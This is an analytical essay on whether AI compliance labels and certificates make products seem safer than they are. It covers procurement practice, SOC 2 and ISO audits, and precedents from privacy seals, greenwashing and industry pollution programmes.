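A compliance label inflates trust only if it raises trust more than the label justifies. Suppose certified tools for recognising skin cancer are wrong in 12% of cases and uncertified ones in 15%. If people see the certificate and lower their estimate of the error rate from 15% to 12%, their new estimate is correct. If they lower it to 5%, they overestimate the tool's safety. If they leave it at 15%, they have ignored useful information.

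People's prior expectations also matter. Someone who expects 30% errors and revises this to 15% after seeing the certificate has reacted five times as strongly as the facts justify, but is still too pessimistic. Researchers therefore have to measure the final belief as well as the change, and compare that belief with the system's real error rate. They can't do this with a trust score of 58 out of 100, because it has no true value to compare it with. When researchers know how many good and bad products hold the certificate, they can use the Bayesian calculation for badges as a benchmark.

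Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often use general ratings to judge whether people trust AI appropriately, without objective evidence of how well the AI performs. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK evaluated 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions, and could earn money for their performance. The design separates what people expect of the system from what they experience while using it. The treatment concerned the model's limitations, but researchers could use the same method to test a certificate.

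*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) extends the comparison with a simulated market in which buyers know less about the quality of AI systems than sellers do. It compares people's reliance on the systems with that of a rational user given the same information, which shows whether a disclosure led to too much reliance or too little. The same experiment would directly test the worry about compliance marketing if it replaced the disclosure with a certificate and controlled how many bad systems held one.

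A simpler test is to ask people about a quality that the certificate does not cover. A data security certificate should barely change people's estimates of a hiring tool's accuracy, unless vendors with good security also tend to have more accurate tools. The investment experiment comes close to this test. TÜV's certificate covered processes, and people rated the adviser's dependability almost the same with and without it. They did not read too much into the certificate, perhaps because the text told them not to.

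To test the phrase "EU AI Act compliant" itself, researchers could show one group a hiring tool with the phrase, a second group the same tool without it, and a third group the tool with the phrase and a sentence explaining which rules it refers to. Each group would estimate how often the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, then use it on past applications whose outcomes the researchers know. If the phrase made people underestimate the errors and accept more of them, and the explanation reduced the effect, that would be strong evidence that the label makes the tool seem safer than it is.

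No one has yet shown that compliance labels make AI seem safer than it is. Labels raised stated trust in some experiments and made little difference in others, and the experiments that found increases generally could not establish how large an increase the label justified. The drop in vigilance before people used a certified system is a warning sign, but it was small and disappeared with use. People who buy AI for others to use may never get that experience, because applicants or patients encounter the tool's mistakes instead.

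## Whether organisations check less once they see a certificate

Participants in the label experiments worked alone and judged an AI system within minutes. A company may take months to buy one and involve its purchasing, security and legal departments. Those departments can check the evidence behind a certificate more easily than a member of the public can, but each may assume another has already done so.

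### How a company buys an AI product

Suppose an employer is considering Brightlane, the invented vendor whose tool ranks job applicants. The purchase would typically go through these steps, although the order varies and small purchases skip some of them:

1. The purchasing department draws up a shortlist. It may drop vendors without a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate before anyone looks at their products.
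2. The security team sends a questionnaire, asking for instance who can see applicants' data and how quickly the vendor would report a breach.
3. The security team requests the SOC 2 report or the certificate as evidence. The vendor may offer it instead of answering the questionnaire.
4. Lawyers review data protection, the vendor's terms and the legal category of the intended use.
5. The personnel department runs a pilot, ideally on past applications whose outcomes the employer knows.
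6. Both sides sign a contract, which may contain warranties and a right to audit the vendor.

Buyers can use a certificate as an initial entry requirement. The British government, for example, requires many of its suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (Asplund, 2026), a piece of investor research, predicts that ISO 42001 will become a standard request too, because large certified companies such as Microsoft put pressure on their own vendors. That forecast is partly based on the AI Act applying in full from August 2026, which the Omnibus has since changed.

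At the second and third steps, the badge replaces a check. *The Assurance Gap*, a paper by HITRUST, which sells a rival security certification, describes buyers who use such reports to approve vendors, shorten questionnaires and decide how often to monitor. This works if the report answers the questions it replaces. It would be a mistake for the employer to shorten the pilot because Brightlane has a SOC 2 report, since the accountant who wrote it did not test Brightlane's rankings.

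The employer could make that mistake even if nobody was careless. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), 30% of organisations said their information security team was mainly responsible for vendor reviews, and 22% named the IT department. KPMG (2026), which sells risk and audit services, surveyed 851 organisations and found that regulation and cyber risk were the main reasons for their vendor-risk programmes. A security team can review a vendor's data protection thoroughly while nobody is responsible for checking whether the model works.

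### Evidence that certificates win business

The best evidence that certificates attract customers comes from ISO 9000, a quality management standard. Like ISO 42001, it covers a firm's procedures, not its products. *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over eleven years. The factories grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to get information about suppliers.

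Signalling theory predicts this, because a buyer who can easily inspect a supplier learns little from its certificate. This pattern also means that buyers, such as employers buying hiring tools, rely on certificates most where they are least able to notice a misleading one. However, a factory that expects to grow may be more willing to pay for a certificate, which would exaggerate the effect.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* covers publicly traded manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. Three years after certification, certified firms had clearly outperformed every comparison group, although the size and timing of the gain depended on the group.

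Investors' reactions to security certificates are less consistent. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices rose after 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification, while *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that they fell. Investors weigh the cost of a certificate as well as the sales it may bring, so share prices are weak evidence of how buyers behave.

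Extra sales do not show that buyers check less. A certificate might get a factory onto a shortlist, and the buyer might then inspect it as thoroughly as any other.

### Whether buyers read the reports

No public survey appears to have measured how many buyers read the SOC 2 reports they collect. NCC Group's *Is a SOC 2 report enough to assess a third party* claims that many organisations "don't read past the first page", and HITRUST describes risk teams that write "SOC 2, yes" in a column. Neither gives a count, and both companies sell services to buyers who worry about this.

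Buyers apparently accepted Delve's near-identical reports without noticing anything wrong, but each would normally have seen only one. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman says in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* that a template becomes obvious when a reader compares any five of an auditor's reports. A company with hundreds of vendors may already have five reports from the same auditor.

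Buyers who read only the auditor's opinion can miss failed tests and gaps in what the audit covered. HITRUST analysed 103 SOC 2 Type II reports from 37 audit firms. All had clean opinions, but 40% listed at least one exception (a test that a control did not fully pass), and those reports averaged 3.6 exceptions each. About 80% of the vendors used outside suppliers such as cloud platforms, and their reports all left out the suppliers' own controls. An AI vendor that runs its product on another company's language model could therefore have a clean report that does not cover how that company handles the data.

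HITRUST gains if buyers lose faith in SOC 2, so its choice of which controls to look for deserves some suspicion. The finding about exceptions is more reliable, partly because CBIZ, an accounting firm with the opposite interest, reports something similar. Its *SOC Benchmark Report* (2024) describes reports with eight to ten exceptions that still received clean opinions. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* adds that auditors must explain a qualified opinion but not a clean one given despite many exceptions.

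SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer must run itself, an average of 8.9 per report according to Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025). A typical one is closing the accounts of employees who leave. A customer who never opens the report will not know that the vendor's security depends on these controls.

### Other reasons for weak checks

The research firm Ponemon Institute conducted the survey for ProcessUnity, which sells software for reviewing vendors. The 1,465 respondents work on vendor risk, and the survey covers vendors of all kinds, not just AI vendors.

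| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of its vendors that an average organisation assesses | 36% |
| Organisations that spend more than 40 staff hours on one assessment | 63% |
| Vendors that never respond to an assessment request | 27% |
| Organisations that get no problems fixed before the vendor starts | 18% |
| Organisations that believe their assessments are effective | 53% |
| Organisations that measure whether they are | 49% |

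The workload alone could explain a lot of superficial checking. The average organisation assesses 951 vendors. At 40 hours each, assessing them all once would take about 38,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 21 people. Only 37% of the organisations have a dedicated budget for this work. Respondents may have been thinking of their largest reviews when they estimated the hours, but few companies could spend 40 hours on every vendor.

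These figures show that buyers make few or shallow checks before relying on a product, but they do not show that certificates are the cause. A security team with no time for a proper review may collect a certificate because it has nothing better to put in the file. Some organisations do not act on the problems they find, and 46% cited an immediate business need for the vendor as a reason for postponing repairs.

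Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing one company's reviews of similar vendors with and without a certificate. If reviewers spent less time on the certified vendors, asked them fewer questions and missed more problems, that would be good evidence that the certificate makes them careless. Ideally, the company would withhold the certificate from randomly chosen reviewers.

### Whether certified organisations have fewer breaches

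A buyer can reasonably check less if certified vendors have fewer problems. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, tested something close to this by comparing how compliant 243 American hospitals considered themselves with their records of data breaches. Compliance was associated with better actual security among hospitals with less mature security operations, but made no difference among those with mature ones.

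If AI vendors are similar, a buyer that requires a certificate may push a disorganised start-up to improve, but will learn little about which of two established vendors is more secure.

A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), compared hospitals that declared to the government that they met its standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that did not. The hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell. The declaration was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders. Hospitals made the declaration themselves, so it was closer to a self-assessment than to an ISO 27001 certificate.

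South Korea's ISMS-P certificate is modelled on ISO 27001. In December 2025, after a data breach at the certified online retailer Coupang, The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* (2025) reported that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered breaches and that none had lost its certificate. The 10% is hard to interpret without a figure for similar uncertified companies, because firms that hold a lot of personal data have more reason to get certified and are also more attractive targets. The lack of revocations is more informative, because buyers have little reason to think that certified companies still meet the standard if none ever loses its certificate. Shin & Kim (2026), a Korean law firm, reports that in April 2026 the government announced an overhaul of the scheme to close the gap between paper compliance and actual security.

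The value of a clean opinion may also depend on the auditor. *Fortifying the nonbreached* studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls. Auditors who had seen a breach at one client were more likely to report serious weaknesses at others, and many of those companies later had breaches. Clean opinions from the same auditors were associated with fewer later breaches.

### Why relying on a certificate can be sensible

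Large suppliers could not operate if every customer inspected them. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) gives the example of Amazon Web Services, which pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young for an audit, covering 92 controls, that all its corporate customers can use. In a summary of his later work, *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld estimates that 29% of S&P 500 companies buy such audits, and that these add about $900,000 a year to what a company pays its auditors.

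He converts that sum into about 3,000 hours of work, equal to 75 customers each doing a 40-hour review. An auditor with access to the supplier's systems will probably also learn more than a customer with a questionnaire.

A report that replaces a questionnaire can increase scrutiny. Vendors fill in questionnaires themselves, often without evidence, and more than a quarter never return them. Buyers who read an independent SOC 2 report instead have stronger evidence, and may get it months earlier.

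Contracts can also partly replace a buyer's own checks. In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) recommend requiring vendors to supply technical documentation, test reports and notice of material changes. A buyer can add a warranty that makes the vendor pay if the product falls short of the vendor's promises.

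A warranty reduces how much checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a bad product costs 50,000 and a check costs 10,000, the check is worthwhile if the chance of a bad product is above 20%. If the buyer could recover 30,000 under a warranty, a bad product would cost it only 20,000, and the chance would have to be above 50%. A warranty from a solvent vendor can therefore justify a lighter review, which a badge cannot do unless it reliably indicates quality. Audit firms typically cannot be held liable for a client's breach, so the vendor's auditor is no substitute for a warranty.

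Because the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, the employer should not accept a warranty that promises only to "comply with the AI Act". The warranty should name those requirements, the date by which the tool must meet them, and a maximum error rate for the rankings. The employer also has to test the tool, or it will not know when it has a claim. Lustigman and Greenbaum warn that contractual protection does not replace understanding the product. A warranty between two companies also does not compensate an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

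### What a buyer can check in an hour

An hour is enough to find out what a certificate covers and whether its issuer is qualified, though not whether the product works well.

| Check | Where to look | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Licence of the SOC 2 auditor | The state accountancy board's register and the AICPA's peer-review records | No licence, or a poor review |
| Accreditation of the ISO certifier | The accreditation body's name on the certificate, then that body's own directory | No accreditation body on the certificate |
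| Scope | The certificate's scope statement, or the system description in the SOC 2 report | It names a parent company or a different product |
| Dates | The certificate's expiry date, or the period the report covers | The period ended over a year ago, or the system has changed a lot since |
| Exceptions | The auditor's list of tests and results, with the vendor's responses | Several exceptions in one area, or no explanation |
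| Legal category | The vendor's written reasons for the category | No reasons, or reasons that contradict the sales page |

The buyer should check the issuer first, because a report from an unlicensed auditor is worthless. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 AICPA peer-review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software, but buyers can look up a firm's record themselves. Reviews generally take place every three years, so a good result may predate the report.

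Kahn Litwin Renza's *How to Review a Vendor's SOC 2 Report*, a guide by an accounting firm, also recommends looking for major system changes during the audit period. For an AI product, the buyer should ask whether the vendor has replaced the underlying model since the period ended. A dashboard on the vendor's trust page is not enough to answer such questions. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that automated dashboards can create "a false sense of control effectiveness" if nobody has assessed the risks properly.

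The legal category may be the quickest thing to check. If Brightlane called its tool "not high-risk", the employer could reject that claim immediately, because the tool profiles applicants, which rules out an exemption.

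## What privacy policies and green claims have shown

A buyer who spends an hour on a vendor's documents does more checking than most people do online. Companies have posted privacy policies since the 1990s and advertised green products for even longer, so researchers have had time to find out how people read such statements and whether the companies that make them behave any better.

### What people think a privacy policy promises

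A privacy policy describes how a company collects, uses and shares people's data. In the United States, a company can have a privacy policy that says it sells its visitors' data.

Many Americans believe otherwise. Joseph Turow, who studies marketing and privacy at the University of Pennsylvania, has asked about this in national surveys since 2003. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compared five of these surveys with one by the Pew Research Center. Each survey gave internet users a false statement about websites that have a privacy policy.

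| Year | People who gave an answer | Statement, shortened | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,155 | The site will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | 1,257 | The site will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | 842 | The site cannot share my information without permission | 73% |
| 2012 | 1,228 | The site cannot share my information without permission | 65% |
| 2014 (Pew) | 1,034 | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 54% |
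| 2015 | 1,399 | The site will not share my information without permission | 63% |

The percentages leave out people who were unsure. They probably still overstate how many people firmly held the belief, because about half of those who guess between true and false will be wrong, and people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads to them.

*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2015 question in a 2022 survey of 2,014 adults. 33% accepted the statement, 44% rejected it and 23% did not know. Among those who gave an answer, 43% were wrong, compared with 63% in 2015. Americans may have learned something in between, but the earlier survey was done by telephone and the 2022 survey almost entirely online, where it is easier to admit ignorance.

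The 2022 survey also asked about HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records. HIPAA does not stop health apps from selling their users' data to marketers, but only 18% of the participants knew this, while 37% thought that it prevented such sales and 45% did not know. An app that advertised itself as "HIPAA compliant" could therefore reassure many people that it would not sell their data, even though the law allows it to.

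People who misunderstood the term "privacy policy" were also more likely to agree that existing laws and company practices protected privacy reasonably well. In both 2009 and 2012, 62% of them agreed, compared with 44% and 40% of those who understood the term. Turow and his co-authors see this as a sign that a misleading label can make people content with weak rules. But a habit of agreeing with interviewers would produce the same pattern, so the link is suggestive at best.

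One proposal would allow only sites that do not share data without permission to use the term "privacy policy". Other sites would use a title such as "what we do with your information". Changing the title would help because few people read the document. According to one estimate cited in the proposal, an internet user who read every policy would spend 25 days a year on it.

Shorter documents take less time to read, but companies still write their own. Apple's App Store, for example, requires developers to describe their data practices in a standard label. The Washington Post spot-checked these labels in January 2021 and found some inaccurate.

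### A privacy seal that worse websites were likelier to hold

Privacy seals offered visitors a way to avoid reading privacy policies. An outside body would check a website's practices, and visitors would only have to look for that body's logo. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which at first reportedly required only that a site have a privacy policy.

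In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether the seal identified better websites. Among about half a million of the most visited sites, he compared members of TRUSTe and of a rival scheme, BBBOnLine, with the rest. He judged each site's quality using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and checked for spyware.

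| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the seal | 924 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy sites among them | 50 (5.4%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Untrustworthy sites among those without the seal | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the TRUSTe seal, so seeing it was a reason to trust a site slightly less. TRUSTe's members included a company whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, and a "free gift" site that brought one test address 485 emails a week.

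Sites with downloads and sign-up forms have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simpler sites, and they may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only those sites. TRUSTe's members still did worse, although the gap was smaller.

The ratings do not show that TRUSTe broke its own rules, which did not limit how many emails a site could send or ban bundled advertising software. Edelman chose SiteAdvisor's tests because he thought users saw the seal as a general sign of good business practice. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, so he had some reason to think well of its ratings.

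BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's scheme, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better in the table, but the difference is three bad sites where about seven would be expected, which is not statistically significant. For the more complex sites, Edelman's estimate has the opposite sign. The bureau later stopped accepting applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, and TRUSTe's seal was easier to get.

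TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year, so it had little incentive to drop them. It revoked two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and found that none required a member to change anything. Some of its requirements repeated existing law, such as the duty to let people unsubscribe from emails.

The seal seems to have become less reliable. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 61 members in July 1998, but 1.8% of members were untrustworthy in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. He had to judge former members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are uncertain. He argues that well-known companies gave the seal a good name, which worse sites exploited before users noticed the change.

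TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

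According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Even if that is right, visitors could not tell which seals TRUSTe had failed to renew properly. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, so any real deterrent had to come from damage to TRUSTe's reputation or the threat of larger penalties for breaking the order.

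### "CFC-free" and other green claims

Greenwashing means misleading people about a company's environmental practices or a product's environmental benefits. For *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007), staff of the marketing firm TerraChoice recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in six large North American stores. They sorted the faults they found into six types.

One type is irrelevance, which covers claims that may be true but do not help anybody choose a greener product. The usual example was "CFC-free". Products such as oven cleaners and shaving gels still carried the words almost 30 years after the law banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In Food24's *Green marketing a hoax*, a TerraChoice vice president translates the claim as "We're obeying the law".

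A "CFC-free" label on shaving gel cannot help buyers tell a good gel from a bad one if no gel contains CFCs. It can still win customers who don't know about the ban and assume that other gels contain CFCs. A hiring tool advertised as "free of emotion recognition" would work the same way, because the AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025. EU consumer law now forbids traders to present such legal requirements as a distinctive feature of their offer. The comparison is weaker for rules that many firms break, because proof of compliance would then set a vendor apart.

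Irrelevance accounted for only 4% of the claims TerraChoice recorded. The most common fault, at 57%, was the hidden trade-off, where a company advertises one green feature and omits more important effects. For example, paper with recycled content may come from a mill that pollutes a river. An AI vendor does much the same when it advertises its data security certificate but not its tool's error rate.

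TerraChoice faulted all but one of the 1,018 products, a result that reflects its criteria as much as the products. According to a commentary in Trellis, a publication on sustainable business, a company that fails to supply proof of a valid claim is not greenwashing in the usual sense. TerraChoice also had an interest in the result because it marketed its own green label.

The best-known European figures come from 2020. According to the European Commission's *Green claims* page, 53% of green claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% have no supporting evidence. Both percentages match *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study by consultants for the Commission in which national legal experts examined 150 selected claims in depth. The experts considered 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated. The study counted a claim as potentially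 misleading if it failed any of these tests, and 80 did.

The Commission's wording is stronger than the evidence, because the consultants wrote "potentially misleading" and examined only 150 claims. Their broader screening of 2,921 web pages and advertisements in 15 countries supports a similar conclusion, though it relied on quick, subjective judgements. About 35% contained an explicit environmental claim, and roughly two-thirds of those (23% of the total) contained at least one that the assessor found potentially misleading.

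The screening also found that textual claims were potentially misleading more often than logos. Assessors flagged text on 21% of all items and logos on 5%. Since 30% of the items had textual claims and 16% had logos, they flagged the text on about 70% of the items that had it and the logos on about 31%. A logo usually refers to a scheme with rules, whereas anyone can write "eco-friendly". Even so, the Commission, which counts 230 sustainability labels in the EU, says that half of all green labels have weak verification or none.

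The European Commission (2021) examined 344 online green claims that it had picked because they looked dubious. In more than half of them, the trader gave too little information to judge their accuracy. Because of this selection, the result does not apply to green claims in general.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

In these studies, assessors judged what companies wrote. For American factories, researchers could also measure how much the companies polluted.

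The chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each company set its own targets, so in principle a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

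Each member company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, though a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had never expelled a company for this by 2000, when King and Lenox published their results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

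King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to study 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies in the programme were dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and the researchers found no evidence that the programme made them improve faster.

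The dirtier companies had not rushed to join the association, though less trustworthy companies may have rushed to join TRUSTe. Most were already members when the association adopted the programme, and the companies that joined or left later looked much like the existing members. Even so, outsiders would have been wrong to take membership as a sign of cleaner production.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, questioned how firmly the data supported the result on improvement. They point out that King and Lenox used two statistical models. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one model, which did not correct for the kind of company that joins. The other model did correct for this and showed no clear difference, perhaps because few companies changed their membership and the production data were poor.

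Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this by using information about each company's other plants. If local politicians press a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, the company may become more likely to join the programme, but the pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana then differ from those at similar plants whose owners did not join, the programme is a likely cause. The method fails if a company copies cleaner technology from one plant to another, and the researchers tested for this.

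Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants in the programme did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for the number of employees, by 7% to 9%. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6% a year, so membership would have cancelled about a year of reductions. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), extends the sample to 3,278 plants.

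ISO 14001 had better results in the study of thousands of American factories. It differs in design mainly by requiring an outside certifier.

| Scheme | Who checked members | What happened to weak members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe, to 2006 | TRUSTe, mostly from the sites' own answers | Two lost their seal in ten years | Members were worse than other sites |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The Better Business Bureau, in detail | Some could not meet the entry conditions | Members were perhaps slightly better, but there were few |
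| Responsible Care, to 2001 | The members themselves | The association had expelled nobody by 2000 | Members cut pollution no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| ISO 14001 | An outside certifier that the factory pays | A factory can fail its audit | Members were often cleaner and improved further |

In the better schemes, unlike the others, someone outside the company looked at evidence and could turn an applicant down. A focus on procedures does not by itself explain why a scheme fails, since neither ISO 14001 nor Responsible Care limits pollution. Payment by the client cannot be the whole explanation either, since ISO certifiers and TRUSTe both charged the organisations they certified.

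That is a plausible reading of four cases, but the schemes also differed in industry, period and customers. A factory that wants ISO 14001 often has a large buyer asking for it, which is itself a reason to improve. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary programmes reduced pollution and others that found them useless or harmful.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names the dangers as adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Moral hazard here means a company joins and then makes less effort because nobody is watching. Free riding means it benefits from the reputation other members have earned. An entry test can keep out the worst applicants, but only repeated checks, like the reviews TRUSTe skipped, deal with members that stop trying after they join.

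An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and that its new security programme included third-party verification. The pollution data in these studies end in 2001, so they cannot show whether these changes helped.

### When the threat of exposure produces silence

Stronger checks on what companies publish can backfire by leading them to publish nothing. Suppose a vendor runs two tests on its hiring tool and finds that it treats men and women equally but marks down older applicants. Publishing the good result would bring in 100,000 euros of business, and publishing the bad one would lose 150,000. If the vendor publishes only the good result and an auditor or campaign group exposes the omission, it loses 300,000. When exposure is likely enough, the vendor does better to publish neither result.

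| Chance of exposure | Publish both results | Publish only the good one | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50,000 | +70,000 | 0 |
| 50% | −50,000 | −50,000 | 0 |

The vendor publishes a half-truth when the chance of exposure is low. Once that chance rises above one in three, it says nothing, so buyers are no longer misled but also lose the accurate information.

If publishing the bad result cost the vendor only 60,000, it would gain 40,000 by publishing both results, and a chance of exposure above 20% would be enough to make it do so. Penalties for selective claims therefore work best on companies with moderately bad news, while those with very bad news publish nothing.

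Assuming the worst about silent vendors works only if buyers know that those vendors have results to hide. To a buyer, a vendor that has never tested its tool looks the same as one that is hiding a failure. A penalty for hiding bad results can even discourage testing, since a vendor that doesn't test has nothing to hide. A law that requires every vendor to test and publish all the results avoids this problem if someone enforces it.

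### How far the comparison with AI holds

The evidence on privacy labels suggests that when a vendor makes a claim such as "responsible AI policy", people may take the existence of the document as a promise about its contents. Most experiments with AI labels have measured how much people trust a label, not what they think it covers, so this mistake could be common without showing up in the results. The records of TRUSTe and Responsible Care also give buyers a reason to look for outside checks and for evidence that some applicants fail.

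A can of shaving gel without CFCs stays that way, but an AI product can change after an assessor has examined it. A vendor can replace the language model in its hiring tool overnight, and if it did so every month, a yearly audit would examine one version in twelve. Certifying the vendor's procedures may work better than testing one version, as long as the procedures require retesting after each change and the auditor checks that the vendor does it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

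It is also harder to agree on what to measure for AI. King and Lenox could add up pounds of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and SiteAdvisor could count emails. Experts may disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair if it selects men and women at equal rates but predicts job performance less accurately for one group. Some things are easier to count, such as how often a medical tool misses a tumour, but vendors do not have to report them in a form that lets outsiders compare products.

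The lack of research showing that certified AI vendors are worse than uncertified ones is weak evidence in favour of AI badges. Researchers needed SiteAdvisor's data to show this for TRUSTe, and the government's record of toxic releases to show it for the chemical industry. In both cases the seal or programme had been running for years before they published the comparison.

Many buyers of AI are businesses, which can demand test reports and negotiate warranties. The surveys about privacy policies therefore apply more to people choosing an AI companion app than to a personnel department choosing software. The nearest precedent for ISO 42001 is ISO 14001, whose audience is also mostly companies. But the people harmed by a factory's pollution were mostly its neighbours, who had no contract with it and could not ask to see its audit. Job applicants are in the same position when an employer buys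 a tool to rank them.

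## How compliance signals change regulators' attention

Government agencies have few inspectors, and a company's certificate or voluntary pledge can influence where those inspectors go. Sometimes officials informally take the pledge as a sign that the company needs less watching. In other cases the law gives lighter treatment to companies that follow a named standard. Economists have measured the informal effect at American factories, but most such provisions in AI law are too new to have a record.

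Suppose a regulator can inspect 100 of 1,000 AI vendors a year, and half of the vendors hold a certificate. If 10% of certified vendors and 30% of the others break the rules, 100 random inspections will find about 20 violations, while 100 inspections of uncertified vendors will find about 30, or 50% more. If 20% of both groups break the rules, the regulator will find about 20 either way, but if it inspects only uncertified vendors, the certified ones will learn that they won't be inspected.

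The regulator could reserve 20 inspections for certified vendors. In the first case, it would find about 26 violations instead of 30, but it would notice if certified vendors started to behave worse.

### Firms that joined a pollution programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Nearly 1,300 companies joined this programme, called 33/50. The targets were voluntary and unenforceable. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", so members could expect neither more inspections nor fewer.

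Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, checked whether that was true. They followed 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 and counted inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. An enforcement action could be anything from a notice of violation to a criminal charge.

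| Share of plants in an average year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants with an inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Other plants with an inspection | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Members' plants with an enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Other plants with an enforcement action | 6.1% | 10.6% |

After the programme began, inspectors visited slightly fewer member plants and more non-member plants. Adjusting for factors such as company size, past violations and local air quality, Innes and Sam found that by 1995 membership had cut a plant's chance of inspection by 26% and of enforcement action by 44%. In a model of the number of inspections, the reduction was 37%.

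These estimates depend on the adjustments. The average number of inspections per plant rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam attribute this to the members' much larger size, since they expected large firms to attract more of the new inspections. The estimates also vary from year to year. The fall in enforcement actions, for example, is statistically significant in 1992 and 1995 but not in 1993 or 1994.

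Whether members earned the lighter treatment depends on how much they cut pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that membership reduced members' releases of the target chemicals by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. If so, inspectors were relaxing their checks on companies that had become much cleaner. But an earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction below 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that it disappeared after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms.

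Even if the 45% is right, inspectors rewarded companies for membership itself as well as for lower releases. Lower releases explain only about six percentage points of reduction in inspections, on top of the 37%. The inspections also checked compliance with the Clean Air Act, whereas the programme asked companies to go beyond their legal duties on 17 chemicals. So a plant could cut its toluene releases and still break the conditions of its air permit.

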